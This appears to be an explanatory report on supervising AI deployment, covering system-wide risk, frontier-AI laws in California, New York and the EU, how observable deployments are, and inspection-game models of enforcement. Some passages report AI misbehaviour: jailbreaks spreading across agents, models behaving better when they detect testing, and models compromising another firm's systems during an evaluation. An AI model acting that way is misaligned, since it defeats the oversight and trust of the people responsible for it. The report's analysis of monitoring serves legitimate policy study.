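# Supervisory tools for monitoring the deployment of advanced AI systems

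## What does it mean to supervise AI, and what is a system-wide risk?

Supervising artificial intelligence (AI) means that officials continually monitor the firms that build and use it, and can require them to change what they do. Other industries have long been supervised this way. Bank supervisors, for example, review the figures that every bank they oversee must send them, visit the larger banks, and can order a bank to hold more capital. Governments started to build something similar for AI in the 2020s, as a few companies began selling general-purpose models that thousands of other firms put into their products.

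The instruments, also largely borrowed, include accident reports, regular data returns, independent audits of what a model can do, exercises based on hypothetical failures, warning indicators, and legal powers to intervene. All of them are limited by observability, meaning how far an outsider can learn, at acceptable cost and delay, where an AI system runs, what it does and what results. A company's use of AI can be harder to observe than a bank's loans, which are recorded in its ledger, because it may take place in an employee's browser or inside software that the company bought for another purpose.

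A developer is a firm that builds an AI model, and a deployer is a firm that uses it in a product or process. For example, OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, and a bank that uses one of them to answer customers is a deployer. The same firm can be both a developer and a deployer.

### Rules, supervision and punishment

Writing rules, supervising compliance and punishing breaches are separate jobs, and New York has assigned each to a different body. The legislature set out developers' duties in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers, will receive and review developers' reports. The Attorney General can sue for civil penalties when, for example, a large developer fails to report an incident or departs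 from its own published safety plan.

A supervisor can act even when no one has broken the law, for example by telling a bank that too many of its loans depend on one town's property market. A legislature, by contrast, has to predict which conduct will do harm, and a prosecutor has to wait until someone breaks the law. With AI, both predicting and waiting are risky. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that legislates early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. According to the report, California addresses this dilemma by letting developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims.

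Supervision is a cycle. The supervisor collects data, assesses them, requires changes where it finds a problem, and checks whether the changes have worked, which produces new data. Suppose a supervisor learns from a yearly return that an insurer lets an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal) settle small claims. The supervisor asks for the error records and finds that the agent overpays one type of claim and that no employee looks at the payments until the end of the month. It requires daily sampling of the payments, and three months later it asks for the samples to check whether the change has worked.

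A public body can be responsible for only part of this cycle. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to collect and review reports of serious safety incidents. The reporting provisions do not give the office power to order a developer to change a model.

### From single firms to whole systems

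In most supervision, examiners assess firms one at a time. They check whether a bank could survive its losses or whether a developer tested its model, and if every firm passes, they consider the sector sound. The financial crisis of 2007–09 discredited that inference. Many banks had exposed themselves to the same housing market, often without knowing how exposed their trading partners were. When mortgage defaults rose, banks sold similar assets at the same time. Each sale was prudent for the bank making it, but together the sales worsened the crisis by pushing prices down and hurting institutions that had been healthy the week before.

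Regulators responded by adding a second layer of supervision, called macroprudential, which aims at the stability of the whole system rather than the soundness of each firm. Under the reforms that followed, chiefly the international bank standards known as Basel III, supervisors can make banks build up extra capital while credit is booming. They also place stricter demands on the banks whose failure would do most damage to others, and require them to plan for their own orderly closure. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the same distinction to AI and classes current safety work as single-firm supervision. Tests for dangerous capabilities and developers' own release policies each concern one model or one decision. Mehta proposes adding system-wide supervision through a shared reporting system and risk metrics like those used for banks.

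The comparison with banking holds in part. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists five sources of systemic risk in finance. It is a report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. Two of the sources have no obvious counterpart in AI deployment at large: heavy borrowing, and the mismatch between deposits that customers can withdraw today and loans that fall due in years. The other three apply well to AI. Many firms can face the same risk, trouble can spread between linked firms, and a vital service can have very few suppliers.

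Measurement carries over less well from banking to AI. Supervisors can add up bank exposures because they are measured in money, but there is no common unit for reliance on an AI model. Even when measuring in money, supervisors missed a great deal. In a later policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues recall that by 2008 AIG, a giant American insurer, had tied itself to much of the financial system through contracts whose extent even its counterparties could not see. They add that the authorities at the time had come to depend on the industry's own reports and assurances about complex derivatives.

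### Ten firms and one model

Checking each firm separately leaves out the risk that many fail together. Suppose ten firms each have an AI service with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that five particular firms fail while the other five keep running is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5 in 100 billion. There are 252 ways to choose the five, so the chance that exactly five fail is about 2.4 in 100 million. Including the cases of six or more failures adds almost nothing. At that rate, at least five of the ten would fail on the same day about once in 113,000 years.

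If all ten firms run on one model that fails on 1% of days, they all fail together whenever it does. At least five firms therefore fail together on 1% of days, or three or four days a year.

No single firm has changed, so an examiner who visits all ten will record the same failure rates in both cases. The average number of failures per day across the group is also the same, at 0.1.

Firm-level checks can even encourage choices that raise system-wide risk. Suppose the shared model fails on only 0.5% of days, half the rate of the firms' own models. The examiner ought to welcome each firm's switch to it, yet the chance of five or more firms failing together rises from 2.4 in 100 million to 1 in 200. Joint failure also becomes more likely when firms share only part of their systems. If a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a common component, such as a cloud provider's login service that fails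 on 0.1% of days, the chance of joint failure is about 0.1%, some 40,000 times the figure for independent firms.

A shared model also has advantages. It fails on only 1% of days, whereas with ten separate systems at least one firm is down on 9.6% of days, and engineers have only one thing to fix when it does fail. Which arrangement is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of firms affected. If each firm's failure does the same harm regardless of what happens elsewhere, the expected harm is identical. But if the firms are pharmacies in one city, customers can go to another pharmacy when one closes, but not when all ten close at once. The case for supervising the system as a whole rests on situations like the second, which will be more common in some industries than in others.

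A supervisor could learn that the firms use the same model by asking each one to name its supplier before anything goes wrong. The supervisor could also infer this from the dates of the failures after a while, but never from failure rates alone.

### How risk spreads between deployments

System-wide risk is the risk of harm that arises from many AI deployments together. In the example above, it arises because firms depend on the same model or cloud provider. Such dependence is already common. Cecchetti and colleagues note that thousands of companies use models that trace back to a very small number of providers, because building and maintaining such models costs so much. Their clearest precedent involves ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows machines around the world, and technicians had to repair each one by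 hand. Firms could reduce the concentration by moving to a variety of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. But this may make deployments harder to observe. Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that decentralised models could escape oversight and create exposures that nobody predicted.

AI systems that behave alike can cause harm even when each works as its designers intended, for example by all selling the same shares on the same news. Cecchetti and colleagues concede that this problem predates AI. Risk managers learn their theory from the same textbooks, and four vendors hold more than half the market for financial risk management software. Automated trading has already produced "flash crashes", including one in US stock-index futures on 6 May 2010, although prices have so far recovered quickly and few institutions have suffered.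 Cecchetti and colleagues dispute some economists' view that AI will make markets more efficient because people are worse at processing information. They argue that this holds only if markets are perfect, which they are not. Buying from different suppliers gives only partial protection. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, that someone discovers against one developer's agents and that then works on similarly built agents from other developers before any one developer's review can catch up.

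Failures can also spread between systems whose firms share no supplier. If an AI system that runs an electricity grid or a telephone network breaks down, digital payments and trading platforms may stop too, turning a technical fault in one industry into a financial crisis in another. A firm in such a chain usually knows its own suppliers and customers but is much less likely to know its customers' customers. A supervisor with authority over only one industry will see only part of the chain.

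Small harms can also add up. If an assistant gives wrong advice about welfare benefits in one conversation out of every 10,000, and the public holds ten million such conversations a day, a thousand people a day get bad advice. Anyone who hears of a single case will think it an ordinary mistake, and there may never be an event that a firm would think to report.

### Who supervises now, and what the laws cover

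California and New York have the most explicit American laws, and they use the same thresholds. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion), including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains one must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California or the new financial services office in New York. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor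 JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), requires large AI companies to write risk frameworks and undergo independent audits every year.

Computing power and revenue measure the developer, not how many other firms depend on a model. The definition of harm in the California and New York laws leaves out even more of system-wide risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". In that incident the model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The thousand daily pieces of bad advice are not a single incident. An outage that stops all ten firms might be one, but it would fall outside the definition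 however much it cost, because a model that simply stops working does none of the listed things. The New York State Senate's text also excludes falls in the value of shares, and therefore much of the damage that a flash crash could do.

Legislators expected the thresholds to become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify which firms and models the law covers.

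In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Article 51 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on criteria that include its number of business users, so the Act gives some weight to how widely a model is used. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the capabilities of a single model, and its duties apply to each model separately, so the term differs from system-wide risk despite the similar name.

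The US federal government has agreements with AI developers but little authority over them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mehta points out that neither that centre nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has a mandate to demand incident reports. By November the department's testing body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White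 House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it had not released the framework.

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force has gone furthest in setting deadlines. In December 2026, it agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). These are pledges, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

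Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. It is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to do anything.

Financial supervisors have real powers and long experience using them, and they can question a bank about the AI it uses. But the main AI developers are outside their remit, as Cecchetti and colleagues stress. The state laws cover developers but not the banks, hospitals and shops that deploy their models. The outcome of the ten-firm example depended on which deployers used which developer's model, and neither financial supervision nor the state laws cover that link.

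## How much of AI deployment can a regulator see today?

Four things are worth knowing about any AI deployment: where the system runs, what it can do, what it actually does, and what effects follow. A regulator has to know where systems run, for example, to find out which firms depend on which model. Different people hold the evidence on each question, and a regulator may have a good answer to one and almost nothing on the rest.

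In one small example from 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine at its office, choosing the stock and setting prices to make a profit. Claude lost money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that a later attempt, with better models and another AI agent as "CEO", went much better, which gave Anthropic fair evidence of what the system could do. But when the same system ran a machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Everyone involved knew where the agent was running and how it had performed before, but that was not enough to predict these failures.

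Sometimes a regulator can see only the effects of an AI deployment. If several pharmacies in a city close on the same morning, the regulator will hear of it within hours but may take weeks to learn that their ordering systems use the same AI model.

An agent's tools also set the limits of its actions, as Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute. ChatGPT, for instance, cannot open a user's Google Drive unless the user gives it a suitable tool. If two insurers run the same model but only one connects it to a payment system, only that insurer's agent can send money to the wrong person, and the developer's own tests will not show which insurer that is.

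### Data centres and developers' servers

The operator of a data centre knows which customers rent its machines, how many chips they use and for how long. A regulator could use those records to learn that somebody had trained a very large model and roughly how large it was. The records would not show what the model was used for, because a million customer-service chats and a research project can occupy the same chips for the same number of hours.

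The California and New York laws place their reporting duties on developers, not on the companies that rent out computing power. The figure that determines whether a model counts as a frontier model therefore comes from the developer. When a developer owns its data centre, no other company has a record to check that figure against. Kwon and Casper (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026) suggest that the total computing power used to run a model could serve as a trigger for oversight. Firms would find a number harder to game than a verbal definition, though Kwon and Casper concede that the total may not track risk.

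Once a model is on sale, requests to it usually pass through servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. The server logs can include the request, the reply, the account that paid and the tools the model called. Stein compared four ways of monitoring agents, and only this kind of data scored well on both breadth and precision. But the logs don't cover what happens after the reply, so they can show that a model drafted a letter refusing somebody a loan, but not whether the bank sent it.

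A regulator sees these logs only if the developer agrees or a law compels it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report, describes two obstacles to sharing them: the logs may contain personal data, and developers have promised their business customers confidentiality. Some developers publish summaries instead, when they choose. Anthropic produces its summaries with Clio, a tool that finds patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy. Its designers acknowledge that it cannot establish for certain what a user intended or observe the full effects on society. Stein thinks that providers probably do not monitor the most consequential uses, so these may be missing altogether.

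### Inside the developer

Developers also use their models themselves, sometimes long before the public can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code. Kwon and Casper say regulators should care about this internal use because employees may work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to change code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Customers, journalists and competitors can't see when something goes wrong, and the developer holds all the records. Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal law, and found three ways that internal deployment can escape each of them.

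California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a model it keeps in-house. Large developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively". A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would ban deployment that fails its requirements, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model that stays inside the company.

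The EU AI Act also covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this would include most working internal systems, though nobody has tested that reading. But the developer must submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures.

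A regulator's information can also be out of date. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects new tools. Each change is minor, and both the EU and the state rules largely leave the developer to decide whether a change is big enough to report. By March the model may be able to do things that nobody assessed in January. The state eventually receives the quarterly summary, but without the underlying test results, and it has no independent way to check the summary.

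The last gap is that a regulator needs facts from a developer's documents to establish that it can demand those documents. It must first show that the law covers the developer's model, which depends on how much computing power went into training and how the company uses the model. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register and renew every two years, so the state at least knows whom to ask, but the register does not list their internal systems. California has no register, but unlike New York's law, its law protects certain employees who report dangers.

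Kwon and Casper read the laws as they stood in January 2026, a year before New York's takes effect, so their argument rests on the laws' wording, not on how any agency has applied them. A determined regulator could interpret "extensively" broadly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests making the term more precise by defining an internally deployed model according to the "privileged tasks" it performs, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under both proposals, the regulator would still rely on what developers choose to write down. By contrast, Kwon and Casper note that the American nuclear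 regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

### Deployers and the sites their agents visit

A deployer's own files are the most likely to record both what a system did and what resulted. A bank that uses a model to answer customers, for example, has the conversations, the complaints and the refunds. The state laws on frontier models do not cover those files. The EU's rules for high-risk systems would cover some of them, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

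Regulators can survey the firms they oversee, and a compulsory survey can obtain private information that no public source contains. But the answers arrive months or a year late, according to Stein, whose example is digital wallets for agents, which developers had begun publishing in January 2025 but surveys had not yet captured.

Firms do not always know which AI systems their own employees use either. A participant in one of the US government's workshops complained of "not knowing who's using what systems where", since employees with an approved AI tool may still use personal accounts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates software that searches company computers for the configuration files of unapproved agents. These files are evidence that an agent is present even when it is not running. But the software reads only the files in the user's profile, so it misses tools that a programmer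 has set up for a single project. Configuration files also do not record what the agent has done.

When an AI agent acts on someone else's website, the evidence is split among several companies. The developer's logs may hold the instructions, the deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do, and the website's owner sees what it did there. The owner may well mistake the agent for a person, because an agent that uses a browser clicks and types as a person would. Researchers have proposed identifiers for agents, but no standard has been widely adopted, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text.

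Even a developer can miss what its models do outside its own systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. When developers then looked harder, they quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

### Open-weight models on private hardware

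Open-weight models are easier to examine than any others because their parameters are public, so anyone can test them, including a regulator that has no agreement with the developer. The site that hosts the files can also count downloads. But after download, whoever runs the model on their own machines decides what to log, and neither the developer nor a cloud company has a copy of those logs. The user may also retrain the model, and tests of the published version then no longer cover the version in use. A participant in the US workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

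Matias and Zhang argue that requiring only developers to report incidents cannot work when developers cannot see those incidents. They want the whole supply chain to report, and they say New York's law does not equip the state to monitor open models or agents. In their most worrying example, from June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A regulator would probably find out about such a worm from the people it had harmed.

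### What practitioners told the US government

These complaints come from workshops that were part of the broadest official survey of the problem so far. Rao and colleagues carried it out for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the survey in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, and its announcement, *New Report*, calls AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space".

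The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal staff, 26 invited outsiders and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the document gives a total of more than 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme. They did the same with excerpts from the literature, starting with 23 papers and reaching 87 by following up citations and suggestions.

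Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure keeps running. Human factors monitoring looks at how people and the system interact. Security monitoring looks for weaknesses that attackers could use, compliance monitoring checks the system against laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers widespread effects on people. None of the six covers where AI is in use, because Rao and colleagues left measuring adoption outside their scope.

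Participants wanted trusted standards, and several said it was unclear what to measure. They described poor information flow between developers and deployers, few incentives to report incidents, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Some gaps are specific to one kind of monitoring. For example, many organisations do not check whether users are breaking their terms of service, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Incident records are also poorly suited to capturing small harms spread across thousands of people, such as wrong advice about welfare benefits.

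The survey is evidence only of what informed people find difficult. The organisers took notes but made no recordings, and a count of remarks measures how often a subject came up, not how serious it is. It is still somewhat interesting that workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers covered security more.

### Counting agent tools from outside

Outsiders can learn something about AI deployment without any firm's cooperation. Stein's study uses the tools that programmers build for AI agents and publish. Most of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server gives any compatible agent access to one or more tools, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet.

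Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the public registry Smithery, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Removing duplicates and unpopular entries, and using a language model to filter out false matches, left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. The language model then classified each tool by whether it lets an agent perceive (read a file), reason (run a calculation) or act (send an email). People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time on that question, and 72% of the time on whether a tool works in one narrow setting or in open ones like the web.

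Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools rose from about 4,900 to 177,000, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. From November 2024, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. (AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, the institute's own summary, gives the starting share as 24%.) The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and the Bank of England was interested enough in this growth to work with the institute on the monitoring.

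The method's main advantage is speed. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. A regulator that watched the public listings would have had months of warning before either release.

The usage figures are less certain than the count of tools. Download data exist for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but an agent may never have used it. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with nine action tools and one reading tool raises the action share even if its owner only uses it to read. On one of the two registries, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so mislabeling a few of them could shift the results.

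The data omit private tools and the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots, which may include some of the most consequential uses. General-purpose tools are also hard to interpret, because a regulator can't tell from the download of a browser tool whether an agent will use it to book a flight or move money. The method would lose its value if agents began writing their own tools as needed. Agents already help programmers write public tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% in 13 months.

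### Traces of AI in government documents

Governments also deploy AI, and they keep some of their uses secret. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found the inventories incomplete. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for evidence that does not depend on disclosure. They cite as a precedent the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 used share prices to work out that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb.

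Their pilot study covers 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese sources, with up to 100 documents per source from each of four periods (2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026). Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into passages and estimated how much of the text AI had written. The estimates for 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were close to zero, which suggests that the detector rarely labels human-written official prose as AI-written.

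By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average share of flagged text was 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones. For the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, the share was 13%. The highest American shares were in an Army journal and the news pages of DARPA, the military research agency. The White House science office showed no signs of AI writing.

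Some of these scores are uncertain because the samples are small. DARPA's score for 2026 is based on 13 documents and has a confidence interval from 0% to 20%, and the White House office's is based on five. The Army journal mostly prints essays by individual officers and researchers, whose writing habits may have little to do with how the Army uses AI. An average of 7% could mean that every document contains a little AI text, or that AI wrote one document in fourteen entirely.

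The method cannot identify which model was used or whether it drafted or edited the text, and it misses any use that leaves no published text, such as military planning. Officials who want to hide their use can paraphrase the output. Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese text, and the company helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running the analysis every month on a fixed set of sources and treating a rise as a reason to look more closely, which is about all the results can justify.

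### How the six places compare

The ratings below are judgements about what a regulator in the United States or the EU can learn today without a special investigation. "Good" means the regulator can find out when it wants to, "partial" means it can find out only in some cases or after a delay, and "poor" means that finding out depends on luck or a firm's goodwill.

| Place of deployment | Where does it run? | What can it do? | What does it do? | What effects follow? |
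|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Partial: operators know their customers, but the state laws do not make them report | Poor: the size of a training run is only a rough guide to ability | Poor: chip hours do not reveal the task | None: the effects occur elsewhere |
| Developer's servers | Partial: accounts identify direct customers, but not always the final product | Good: outsiders can test a model that is on sale | Partial: logs are detailed, but regulators mostly see published summaries | Poor: logs end at the model's reply |
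| Internal deployment | Poor: New York will register developers, but not their internal systems | Poor: states receive summaries without the test results | Poor: nobody outside can check the developer's account | Poor: no customers or journalists are present to notice |
| Deployer's product | Partial: financial supervisors can ask, but surveys are slow and staff use personal accounts | Partial: it depends on which tools the deployer has connected | Poor: the logs stay with the firm | Partial: complaints and losses surface, often with no mention of AI |
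| Agents on third-party sites | Poor: an agent in a browser can pass for a person | Partial: public listings show what tools exist, but not which agent has them | Poor: several companies each hold part of the record | Partial: the site's owner may notice damage but be unable to trace it |
| Open-weight models on private hardware | None: the trail ends at the download | Good for the published version: anyone can test it, but users can retrain it | None: no log has to leave the machine | Poor: victims may report harm without knowing which model caused it |

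## How does the choice of tool depend on what can be seen?

A regulator that cannot watch an AI deployment can still influence the firm behind it, because the firm has to consider what would happen if the regulator discovered a violation. Economists have studied how people weigh that risk since the 1960s, first for crime and arms control, later for pollution, insurance and bank loans. Their models help explain which tools stop working as a deployment becomes harder to observe.

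Much of this work starts from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more by doing so than by doing anything else. If they are indifferent to risk, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty matters, so a 10% chance of a €600 million fine deters a firm as well as a 20% chance of a €300 million fine. Catching offenders uses up money, while a fine only transfers it. A government can therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more.

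This saving has limits. Becker cites estimates that, for seven American felonies, the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the punishment did. Those offenders were individuals, so the result may not carry over to companies. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. Once the fine reaches that amount, the regulator can deter more breaches only by finding more of them, which with AI depends on what the regulator can observe.

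### The inspection game

In Becker's model, offenders respond to the chance of getting caught. But inspectors also respond to offenders, since they have little reason to visit firms they expect to be following the rules. Inspection games model both responses. The field grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995).

Suppose a rule requires firms to run safety tests before they update an AI model. A firm that skips the tests gains *c* but pays a fine *F* if caught. An inspection costs the regulator *k* and finds an existing breach with probability *d*. Each find is worth *B* to the regulator. If the regulator always inspected, firms would comply and inspecting would waste money. If it never inspected, firms would skip the tests and inspecting would become worthwhile. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium,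 in which each side chooses randomly between its two options, at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent between its own.

If the inspection rate is *q*, a firm that breaks the rule gains *c* and expects to pay *qdF*, so it is indifferent when *q* = *c*/(*dF*). If the breach rate is *p*, an inspection costs the regulator *k* and brings it *pdB* on average, so the regulator is indifferent when *p* = *k*/(*dB*).

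Let *c* = 60, *F* = 600, *k* = 2 and *B* = 40, in millions of euros. If inspections find every breach (*d* = 1), the regulator inspects 60/600 = 10% of firms, and 2/40 = 5% of firms break the rule. If inspections find only a quarter of breaches, the regulator has to inspect 40% of firms, and 20% of firms break the rule.

| | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms inspected | 10% | 20% | 40% |
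| Firms in breach | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Inspections that find a breach | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Firms in breach that escape | 4.5% | 9% | 18% |

The share of inspections that find a breach is the same in every column. A regulator that finds a breach in one inspection out of twenty therefore cannot tell whether 5% or 20% of firms are breaking the rule, unless it knows what share of breaches its inspectors miss. It could estimate that share by having them inspect systems that contain planted faults.

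Below *d* = 0.1, no inspection rate deters a firm from skipping the tests, because the expected fine would be less than the €60 million it gains, even if the regulator inspected every firm every time. Inspections would still pay for themselves down to *d* = 0.05, but they would punish breaches without preventing any.

### Why a larger fine may not reduce breaches

The fine does not appear in the formula for the breach rate. If the legislature doubles the fine to €1.2 billion, then with perfect detection the inspection rate falls from 10% to 5%, and 5% of firms still break the rule. At first, more firms comply. Inspectors then find fewer breaches, so they inspect less, and firms start skipping tests again until the breach rate returns to 5%.

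Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for a game between drivers and the police. He accused deterrence theorists of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is to treat an opponent as part of nature when he actually reacts to what others do. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same result for an AI system and its auditor. It finds that a heavier penalty for the system reduces auditing, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards.

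But Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that Tsebelis's result holds only in some cases. It fails in the example above if the regulator values a find more when the fine is larger, for instance because it keeps the money. *B* then rises with *F*, and breaches fall. The result also fails when inspectors are scarce. Suppose the regulator has staff to inspect only 8% of firms. At a fine of €600 million, the expected penalty is €48 million, less than the gain, so every firm breaks the rule. Doubling the fine raises the expected penalty to €96 million, more than the gain, and the breach rate drops to 5%. New AI regulators will probably be short of qualified staff, so larger fines could well help them at first.

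### Committing to random inspections

The outcome is much better if the regulator can commit in advance to an inspection rate, whatever it expects to find. Suppose it commits to inspecting slightly more than 10% of firms. If inspections always detect breaches, breaking the rule is no longer profitable, so every firm complies. The regulator does almost the same number of inspections as before, but breaches fall from 5% to zero. Larger fines also become useful again, because doubling the fine would let the regulator commit to half as many inspections.

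Game theorists call this "inspector leadership". *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces the idea to Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s and studies an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. In the simplest version, where a caught firm loses as much as it would have gained, an inspector with one visit for four quarters should use it in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter and 1/3 in the third. When the inspector commits to such a schedule, the firm complies as long as a visit remains, but after the last visit it can break the rules without being caught. A regulator that promises one audit a year should therefore keep the right to make further visits.

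Committing to inspections is difficult because inspectors who expect to find nothing are tempted to stay at home, and a finance ministry may ask why it is paying for them. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) suggests letting one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or drawing the sample in a way that outsiders can check against public records. Without such commitment, the paper finds, a regulator in a long relationship with a firm does best with predictable inspections, because the firm notices at once if one is missed. Predictable inspections work only when compliance tends to last. If a firm's compliance can change from one day to the next, the cost of enforcing the rule this way grows without limit. AI models that developers retrain every day may be close to that case, so there is a strong reason to make inspections random and to bind the regulator to them.

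Inspectors' methods matter as much as how often they inspect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company with 20 controls on its handling of data. An auditor checks eight of them and has an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in any control it checks. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three. The paper concludes that regulators should improve detection or targeting instead of adding auditors. That conclusion depends on costs, because the formula gives equal weight to the detection rate and the share of controls checked. In this example, perfect detection would raise the chance per audit only to 40%, while checking all 20 controls would raise it to 80%.

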